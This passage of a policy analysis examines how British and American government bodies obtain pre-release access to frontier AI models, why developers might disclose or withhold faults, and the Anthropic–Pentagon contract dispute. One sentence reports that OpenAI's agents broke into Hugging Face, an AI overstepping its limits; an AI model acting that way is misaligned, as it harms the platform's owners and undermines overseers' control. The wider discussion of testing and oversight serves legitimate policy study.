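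Secrecy lowers the other term, L. TIME found that the institute, citing security and intellectual property, often did not publish its results or reveal whether companies had acted on them. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the policy research group CEPA, praises the institute for publishing its methods and findings. Both descriptions are partly true. The institute releases its testing software and regularly publishes research, but it chooses which results on individual models to make public and shares some work only with certain companies and government agencies. A developer therefore has to trust other people besides the testers.

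Companies are also reassured that the institute cannot punish them, although the rest of the government has plenty of reasons to reward or please them. TIME notes that ministers have an incentive not to antagonise firms that could expand or withdraw a valuable local industry. The Google DeepMind memorandum covers safety testing, a version of Gemini for schools in England and possible AI tools for government departments. Its published terms give the company no advantage in public contracts, so this is not patronage in Scott's sense. But a minister who wants the schools project to succeed may not welcome a damaging test result. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, asked the company whether the institute could stay objective about a research partner. William Isaac, a director at Google DeepMind, answered that the research was "a separate kind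 of relationship", that no money changed hands and that the results would be public. He did not directly address the effect on testing.

### Whether a legal power would get more

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models, set conditions for release and intervene when harm appeared. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises its argument that the AI Security Institute has excellent technical staff but depends on the companies' cooperation, and that no regulator has to act on its findings. Under the present arrangement, a company could receive an alarming report and still release the model the next day.

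Defenders of the voluntary system can reply that testers would get less help from companies under compulsion. A statute could require a company to provide a model for ten days, but it would be much harder to draft one that obliged engineers to build special versions for the testers, meet them every week and explain how the safeguards work. Compulsion could also make companies guarded, as mine managers in New South Wales became after the government began to prosecute. In the dispute over weights, British officials likewise decided that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing a demand.

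The reply is a stronger argument against letting the institute itself punish companies than against giving somebody a right of access. Fines do little to bring out hidden faults, but a refusal to hand over a model is obvious at once. A law could therefore easily secure access as a minimum, and companies could still offer more. The testers could remain separate from the regulator that decides about releases, as NASA, which collects pilots' safety reports, is separate from the aviation regulator. The hard part would be deciding what the testers must tell the regulator. Companies would treat them as part of the regulator if they had to pass on everything, but the regulator would learn little from their work if they passed on nothing.

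A law could also address the current system's weak accountability to Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a September letter to the institute's director, Liam Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date when members were away. The institute may simply have been busy, since its incident happened at the end of July. But MPs have few ways other than such meetings to find out whether a body that works largely in private is too close to the companies.

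### Washington's request

In September 2026 the institute lost early access to an important model because of a decision in Washington. The United States had already intervened that year, when it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Britain asked for an exemption and the administration refused. The institute kept some access, though. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute had examined Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. In late July it was testing Mythos 5.

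Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access beforehand. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, although similar American organisations had access. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that people in Whitehall and at the institute were concerned.

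Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said that the administration wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the prime minister, who was at the United Nations that week promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety.

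The official's reason is plausible. If a model can find serious flaws in software, a government will want to repair its own systems before anyone else sees what the model can do. A short delay might have been enough for those repairs. But pre-deployment testing takes place in the few weeks before a release, so a delay of that length can prevent it.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, tried to reassure Parliament in a letter to a committee earlier in September. He acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1, but pointed out that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and credited its "trusted relationships" with developers. He may well have been right about those relationships, since nobody had accused the institute of leaking or the companies of deceit. But a company could have trusted the testers completely and still withheld the model from them.

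The calculation can include this by adding a cost c, for displeasing the White House, which the company pays however well the British officials behave. Without penalties for refusing, the company then shares the model only when

q < (b − c)/(b + L).

With b and L both at 8, a penalty for refusing (c) of 3 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.31. If c is 8 or more, the company shares the model even when it is certain of unfair treatment. For Anthropic and OpenAI, c could be large. The request was not an order, but it came from a government that had recently blocked one company's exports and could make trouble for both.

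Weeks later, on 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account of the story, described the change as a sign of a softer attitude to international work on AI safety. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the news rests on one newspaper's reporting. The reported change only permits early access, and each developer still decides whether to share its next model.

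Britain now knows that it can lose access without any failure on its part or the companies'. The British and American institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, but this did not stop the White House from making its request. A published rule, such as a fixed period for American review followed by British testing, would have let the British institute plan. Instead, its position is close to that of a client under patronage, because it has only an informal permission that a stronger government can withdraw as easily as it gave it.

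A British law would have been little help in September. Regulators usually back a legal demand for a model by threatening to keep the product off the market, and Mythos 5.1 was not on sale in Britain. Even a large fine would have forced Anthropic to choose between the British government and another with far more power over it. The institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. In July 2026 it found that two of the strongest, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. If it relied on open-weight models alone, it would be roughly half a year behind on the dangers it was set up to find early.

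### Britain's promised law

Britain has not given the institute legal powers. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark, answering a question about mandatory testing before release, said that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" to meet its manifesto commitment (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September Onwurah wrote to Narayan to ask whether ministers thought the companies' voluntary commitments were enough or were considering new statutory requirements. Even a bill introduced that autumn is very unlikely to have become law by December 2026. The institute's work with developers therefore still rests on voluntary agreements, including one with Google DeepMind that is due to end in late 2028.

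## The US testing centre: agreements that outlived their authors

The American counterpart of the British institute cannot compel developers either, and it has far less money. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It has had three names since 2023, and three people ran it between April and July 2026. Its agreements with AI companies have lasted through these changes, although the officials who first negotiated them worked for a different president.

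### From safety to standards

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, soon after an executive order on safe AI. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

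Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the agreements survived. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

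The centre's work changed less than the language used to describe it. Lutnick told the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as AI helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The logging fault in the opening example is not clearly one of these risks, so a company might wonder whether the centre wanted to hear about it.

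Lutnick also made the centre industry's main point of contact in the government and gave it the job of helping to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. A body that advocates for an industry has some reason to test it leniently, though nobody has produced evidence that the centre's testers did so.

### What the agreements provide

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It had also renegotiated the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan that Trump published in July 2025. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes what the centre gets from them:

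- tests of models before release, assessments after release, and joint research;
- in many cases, versions of the models with safeguards reduced or removed;
- the option of testing in classified settings;
- help from evaluators across the government, who also give feedback through a taskforce that the centre convenes.

By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* quotes Microsoft as saying it was taking part because the centre's technical and national security expertise complements the company's own testing.

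For a company thinking of reporting a fault, the most worrying of these terms is the involvement of officials from other departments. NIST's announcement included no rule about what those officials may do with what they learn, and some of them may be colleagues of the officials who buy AI models.

Congress has never written the centre or its agreements into law, and either side can withdraw from the agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not cover every frontier developer. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the May 2026 announcement had disappeared within a week, and that the Commerce Department did not immediately explain why.

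### Three directors in four months

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to become the centre's director in April 2026. The White House pushed him out after four days. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, published by Tom's Hardware, cites a Washington Post report that officials were concerned about his links to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that a Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

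A tester's former employer is a reasonable concern, but Burns had dealt with the financial conflict by giving up his stake, as the chair of the British institute did, and the centre could have kept him away from tests of Anthropic's models. The administration did not object to former laboratory staff in general, since Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, stayed on as the centre's head of AI safety. If the Post's account is right, Burns lost the job because of a quarrel between his former employer and other parts of the government. Other developers could conclude that the centre's leadership depends on who is in favour at the White House.

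His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary, but the April statement Mitchell quotes introduced him as the next director and didn't mention that. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while continuing to run NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

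### An executive order and a halt to publication

In June the administration moved much of the authority over testing to the security agencies. The trigger was Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed officials. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, appears in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the agencies 60 days to build a system that works roughly as follows:

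1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of government networks, takes part in developing a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. Its director decides when a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model meets that description.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
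4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a more demanding draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14. The signed order added the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. It does not mention the centre, which had been doing this kind of testing for almost two years.

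A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. The article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited people familiar with the matter. They said that White House officials had also ordered the deletion of the May announcement, and that some in the administration resented Cairncross for taking over work the centre already did. A White House spokeswoman replied that the entire administration was working closely together.

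The halt was partial. In July the centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In Khanna (2026), a letter, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China cites this assessment but complains that the centre had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan had directed it to publish them. In November the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. The centre therefore still publishes its methods, but it has mostly stopped publishing results, which would show whether it is willing to embarrass a company.

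Objections also came from Trump's own party. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), the Republican Ted Budd accepted that the NSA should have a role because of its cybersecurity expertise, but asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre had become a "trusted resource" for leading developers.

### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger centre

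On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a plan that would have made the centre, and not the NSA, the main examiner of frontier models. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company proposed that:

- Congress should make the centre permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly at competitive pay;
- once the centre had the capacity, the most capable models would have to pass through its evaluation before public release;
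- the centre could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release;
- a developer could release its model without penalty if the centre missed a legal deadline;
- developers would publish the findings and explain how they had responded;
- federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

Companies rarely ask for more regulation of themselves. OpenAI may have done so because it wanted a competent examiner, a weak one, or protection from a harsher one.

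Some of the plan makes sense only if OpenAI wanted the centre to do its job well. OpenAI asked for secure computers on which the centre could run classified tests, and for staff and data from the agencies that know most about biological and nuclear weapons. A private company cannot easily get that help elsewhere, and it makes disclosure more worthwhile. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had credited the centre with providing some of it in 2025.

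By mid-2026 the relationship was producing fewer visible results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the companies' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The American centre may have found fewer because the British institute had more than three times as many staff, or it may have reported its findings privately. Either way, a company that wanted only technical help was already getting more of it from the British institute.

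The weak-examiner explanation rests on the limits OpenAI built into its plan. The centre could not stop a launch, and the deadline rule would let a model through whenever the testers were short of people or computers. The duty to be tested would begin only when the centre was ready, which might take years if Congress did not pay for it. In aviation, NASA's reporting system works alongside an FAA that can ground aircraft. OpenAI's plan included fines or other consequences for companies that broke the transparency and reporting rules, but no body that could hold back a dangerous model.

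However, OpenAI asked for the centre to have more money, compulsory tests and published findings. The centre had $10 million a year and no legal powers, so a company that wanted weak oversight could have kept quiet. Other developers also did not share OpenAI's view of the veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that eight days later Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

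Fear of a harsher examiner best explains the timing. Drafts of the order had been circulating since May, and OpenAI had talked to officials about preserving the centre's power. Analysts told the Journal that companies might worry that security officials would judge a model risky and slow its release. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) identifies the choice between civilian scientists and the NSA as the main difference between the two documents.

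Events soon made that fear look reasonable. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to switch off both models for everyone. The department took 18 days to fully lift the controls. In the meantime, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. In a second U.S. Senate letter (2026), five Democratic senators objected to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" and asked what notice companies could expect and what chance they would have to rebut or appeal a decision.

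The centre did not protect anyone in June. Transformer reports that Fall's office seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline and that he received a briefing on its abilities, but that the centre's work had little influence on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president made that decision among themselves.

OpenAI asked for mandatory tests, which go further than the order. Fear of the NSA cannot fully explain this, because asking for the same voluntary scheme under the Commerce Department would have addressed that fear. Most likely, OpenAI wanted an examiner that could find faults but not stop a launch, and it made its case in June because the alternative was an intelligence agency.

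### The administration's reasons

By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) explains that an order of 29 September had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA and based on reporting by The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

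The next month two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes an agency with no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The administration and its defenders have offered three justifications for its treatment of the centre, some better than others.

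National security is a serious reason for some secrecy. A public report on which software a model can break into would also help attackers, and the NSA knows more about such attacks than a standards agency does. But these are stronger reasons for withholding particular details than for a general halt. The British institute, after all, had published its results on Mythos Preview within days.

Coordination is a stronger argument for the move. A White House official told The Information that problems in working with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. Similar problems had appeared in June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, over who should lead the response to powerful models. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief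 Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reports that when the White House set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, it did not name the centre among the agencies involved. The centre's testing is not much use if nobody consults the testers when decisions are made. Lutnick had also invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so the move was not simply imposed on his department.

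The hope of greater prominence is harder to assess. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". By November the centre had not received that money. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, raised its actual resources to about $15 million in 2026, by Transformer's count.

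Critics of the move told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. In June, the companies had worried that security officials would be too hard on them. An informal reporting line makes both possible, since officials could bury a favoured company's bad result and act on a similar one against a company that had annoyed them. As with patronage, the lack of formal terms would make it hard for outsiders to prove that either had happened. Publishing the framework for testing models would give some protection, but CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had not released the version it completed in August.

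### What a developer can expect

Suppose the head of safety had reported her logging fault to the centre in April 2026, when it was a civilian measurement agency whose director, Fall, had just arrived. Fall had left by the end of July. By November, some of the officials who could read her report were answering informally to the White House, where the national cyber director had pushed to give security more weight in judging models. Even if everyone had kept their promises to her, she would have based her decision on an institution that no longer existed in the same form.

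The disclosure calculation shows how much turnover matters. Without inspection, and with the figures used earlier, the company reports only if it puts the chance of unfair treatment below 0.2. Suppose the person deciding for the company puts it at 0.1 for the present director, whom she has met, and at 0.5 for an unknown successor. If there is an even chance that the successor will take over before anyone acts on the report, the overall figure is 0.3, so she does not report, even though she trusts everyone she has dealt with. Turnover also weakens the officials' reason to keep their word.

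Yet the companies did not leave. Three of them signed new agreements within weeks of Burns's removal, and two sources told Transformer in July that testing was continuing as before. One reason is that the scientists stayed longer than their directors. Another is that giving testers access to a model takes much less trust than telling them about a fault they would probably miss, because access reveals only what the testers can find for themselves. Refusing access might also have angered a government that had just shown it could take products off the market. There is no public evidence on whether companies volunteer faults. The agreements seem well suited to preserving access from one administration to the next, but voluntary disclosure depends on what people expect of particular officials, and the centre has been losing such officials every few months.

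A bipartisan bill from Representative Jay Obernolte could make the centre more stable by writing it into law with $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that sum, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources gave a different reason, a House rule that limits what such bills can authorise.

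More money would help the centre find more faults on its own. But a fixed term for the director and a published limit on who may see companies' reports would probably do more to encourage companies to disclose faults, and both would cost almost nothing. Congress could add them to the bill without deciding whether the centre should ever be able to stop a release.

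## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a customer that could also punish

The dispute that seems to have led to the testing centre losing its director, Collin Burns, began over a military contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. An unhappy customer can normally only buy elsewhere, but the Pentagon also had the power to declare its supplier a danger to national security, and it used that power in March 2026.

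Much of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She ruled mostly for Anthropic, but the two sides agreed on most of the facts she sets out.

### Two restrictions

Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. For a long time the Pentagon had no problem with these limits, and it gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

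In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In one reply, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of lawful use.

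By January 2026 both sides were arguing in public. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. On 24 February he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

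Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

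### A power meant for saboteurs

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared that foreign intelligence services and other enemies could plant faults in equipment the military bought from a global industry. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is similar but worded more broadly. Governments had rarely used either power. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, knew of only one earlier public case, from September 2025.

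If the Pentagon cancels a contract, the supplier loses one customer, but a designation also affects the Pentagon's other suppliers. A company that builds software for the Pentagon has to stop using Claude in that work. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it is unclear whether this covers a payroll system that runs on Claude, or a tool the same staff use on other projects, so some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether.

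The effects spread well beyond weapons. The Treasury, the State Department and the agency that oversees housing finance all stopped using Claude. An Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to express concern. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

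A customer's power to punish can make refusing its terms much more expensive, as a rough calculation shows. If Anthropic refused the clause and lost only its contract, the cost was at most $200 million. If the other measures cost it a further $2 billion, a low reading of its own estimate, the total would be $2.2 billion, or 11 times as much. Even if the company saw a 50% chance that a court would cancel those measures, the expected cost would be $1.2 billion, six times the value of the contract. Anthropic had a reason to make its losses sound large in court, but even a tenth of the extra $2 billion would have doubled the cost of refusing.

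The Pentagon did not act as though it feared sabotage by Anthropic, a company the government was punishing but still needed. On 4 March, two days after Michael had signed a memorandum calling Anthropic a "hostile party", he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, because the model was deeply embedded in its systems. In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos.

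### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military supply during a war. So from April, other agencies could use Claude, but the Pentagon could exclude it from its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work.

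| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Much the same, plus extracting data, and "otherwise manipulate" in place of "otherwise subvert" |
| Court | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

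Lin found that the government's case had come down to a claim about trust. In his March memorandum, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that this was impossible. A deployed model does not change, Anthropic cannot reach it or see what users ask it, and the Pentagon tests every new model before using it. The government then argued instead that a future model might arrive with hidden changes. Lin replied that the same was true of many suppliers, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and criticised the government in public.

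Lin ruled that the measures were unconstitutional retaliation for speech. Some of the strongest evidence was in Michael's own memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. She also ruled that the government should have given the company notice and a hearing first, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary under the 2010 law. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

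In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the word "manipulate" as covering any arrangement or control of a product, whatever the motive. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had already refused some requests from government users. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon reasonably worried that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant under the 2018 law.

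The majority also saw no retaliation. The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's AI safety advocacy for years and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits, so the judges thought it had acted because of the contract. They allowed the hearing to come after the designation because the Pentagon had needed to move quickly, and they accepted its preference for breaking with Anthropic completely over reviewing each system that used Claude.

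Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only deceptive or subversive acts. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Others that might qualify for the designation, according to the National Law Review, include software companies that can cut off customers for not paying or send out updates.

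Henderson's reading seems better, because a definition that fits nearly every software supplier does not help identify the dangerous ones. The secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the majority deferred to Hegseth on those findings too, so they offer little protection.

The two courts agree more than the headlines suggested. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the two cases involved different laws. The courts do disagree on retaliation, but they were judging different measures. A dispute over contract terms is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not why the housing finance agency had to stop as well, or why Hegseth tried to forbid arms manufacturers from doing any business with Anthropic.

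### Whose word to rely on

The Pentagon's case about trust is stronger than its legal tactics made it look. A commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know that it will work. Michael said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them for permission in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. Nobody directing a missile defence could accept that. According to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque to evaluate like hardware. If so, the military can't resolve the problem by testing alone and has to rely partly on the maker's good faith.

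The government's side also has a democratic argument, that voters can remove a president who misuses weapons but have no say over a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026) makes the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

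Anthropic argues that it could not rely on the Pentagon's word either. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That is some reassurance, but the Pentagon would not put those limits in the contract in the form Anthropic wanted. A promise to stay within the law is also weak when the government's own lawyers interpret the law, often in secret. Another article in Lawfare argues that "lawful" now covers more than it used to, and that this administration might not stay within even those broader limits.

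Developers usually have the information advantage, but here the customer also had one. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so even with both restrictions in the contract, it would have depended on the Pentagon to comply with them. The clause amounted to trusting the Pentagon while limiting its discretion in two ways, much as Baier describes trust. The Pentagon could reduce its own uncertainty by testing each model before deploying it, but Anthropic had no comparable way to check how the Pentagon used Claude.

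The Pentagon could also have avoided relying on trust by buying from another supplier, with the help Amodei had offered. Its best counterargument is that a contractor might still build Claude into a military system without asking. Lin pointed out that Michael had not given this reason in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to deal with the problem. Protecting the military from a supplier it distrusted did not require a government-wide ban.

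The case gives the head of safety with the logging fault a new reason to worry. When Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, he told a customer about a weakness in his product. Because Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into its models, the appeals court could treat those restrictions as manipulation. A company that trained its model to refuse the same tasks without saying so would be a worse supplier, but it would give the government less to use against it.

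### How other developers responded

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the announcements on 27 February. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". As a competitor, he was not a neutral judge of the contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, and so did four technology trade associations. No rival developer filed one there in the first month.

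There is no good evidence that the punishment taught other developers to comply. Hegseth told Anthropic before the designation that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, which suggests that some were already willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI may have signed because it feared the same treatment, wanted the business, or thought its safeguards were good enough. The contracts are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot compare the terms developers accepted before and after March.

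There is also no good evidence that companies became more guarded. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies said that the measures would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks. Both groups probably know the industry's mood, but they were writing to help Anthropic win, and they described fears about the future. Mondaq's *Anthropic's Supply Chain Designation* advises AI companies to treat the dispute as a warning about government contracts. Lawyers often give such advice, and it doesn't show that any company has taken it. The testing centre's new agreements in May show only that developers were still willing to give access.

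Anthropic's own conduct is easier to observe. It kept both restrictions and continued to call for regulation. It briefed several agencies on Mythos in the spring, before making the model available outside the company, and helped them use it to find weaknesses in important software. Punishment did not stop it from sharing information, but a company with less money or less demand for its products might have reacted differently.

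### What the lawsuits achieved

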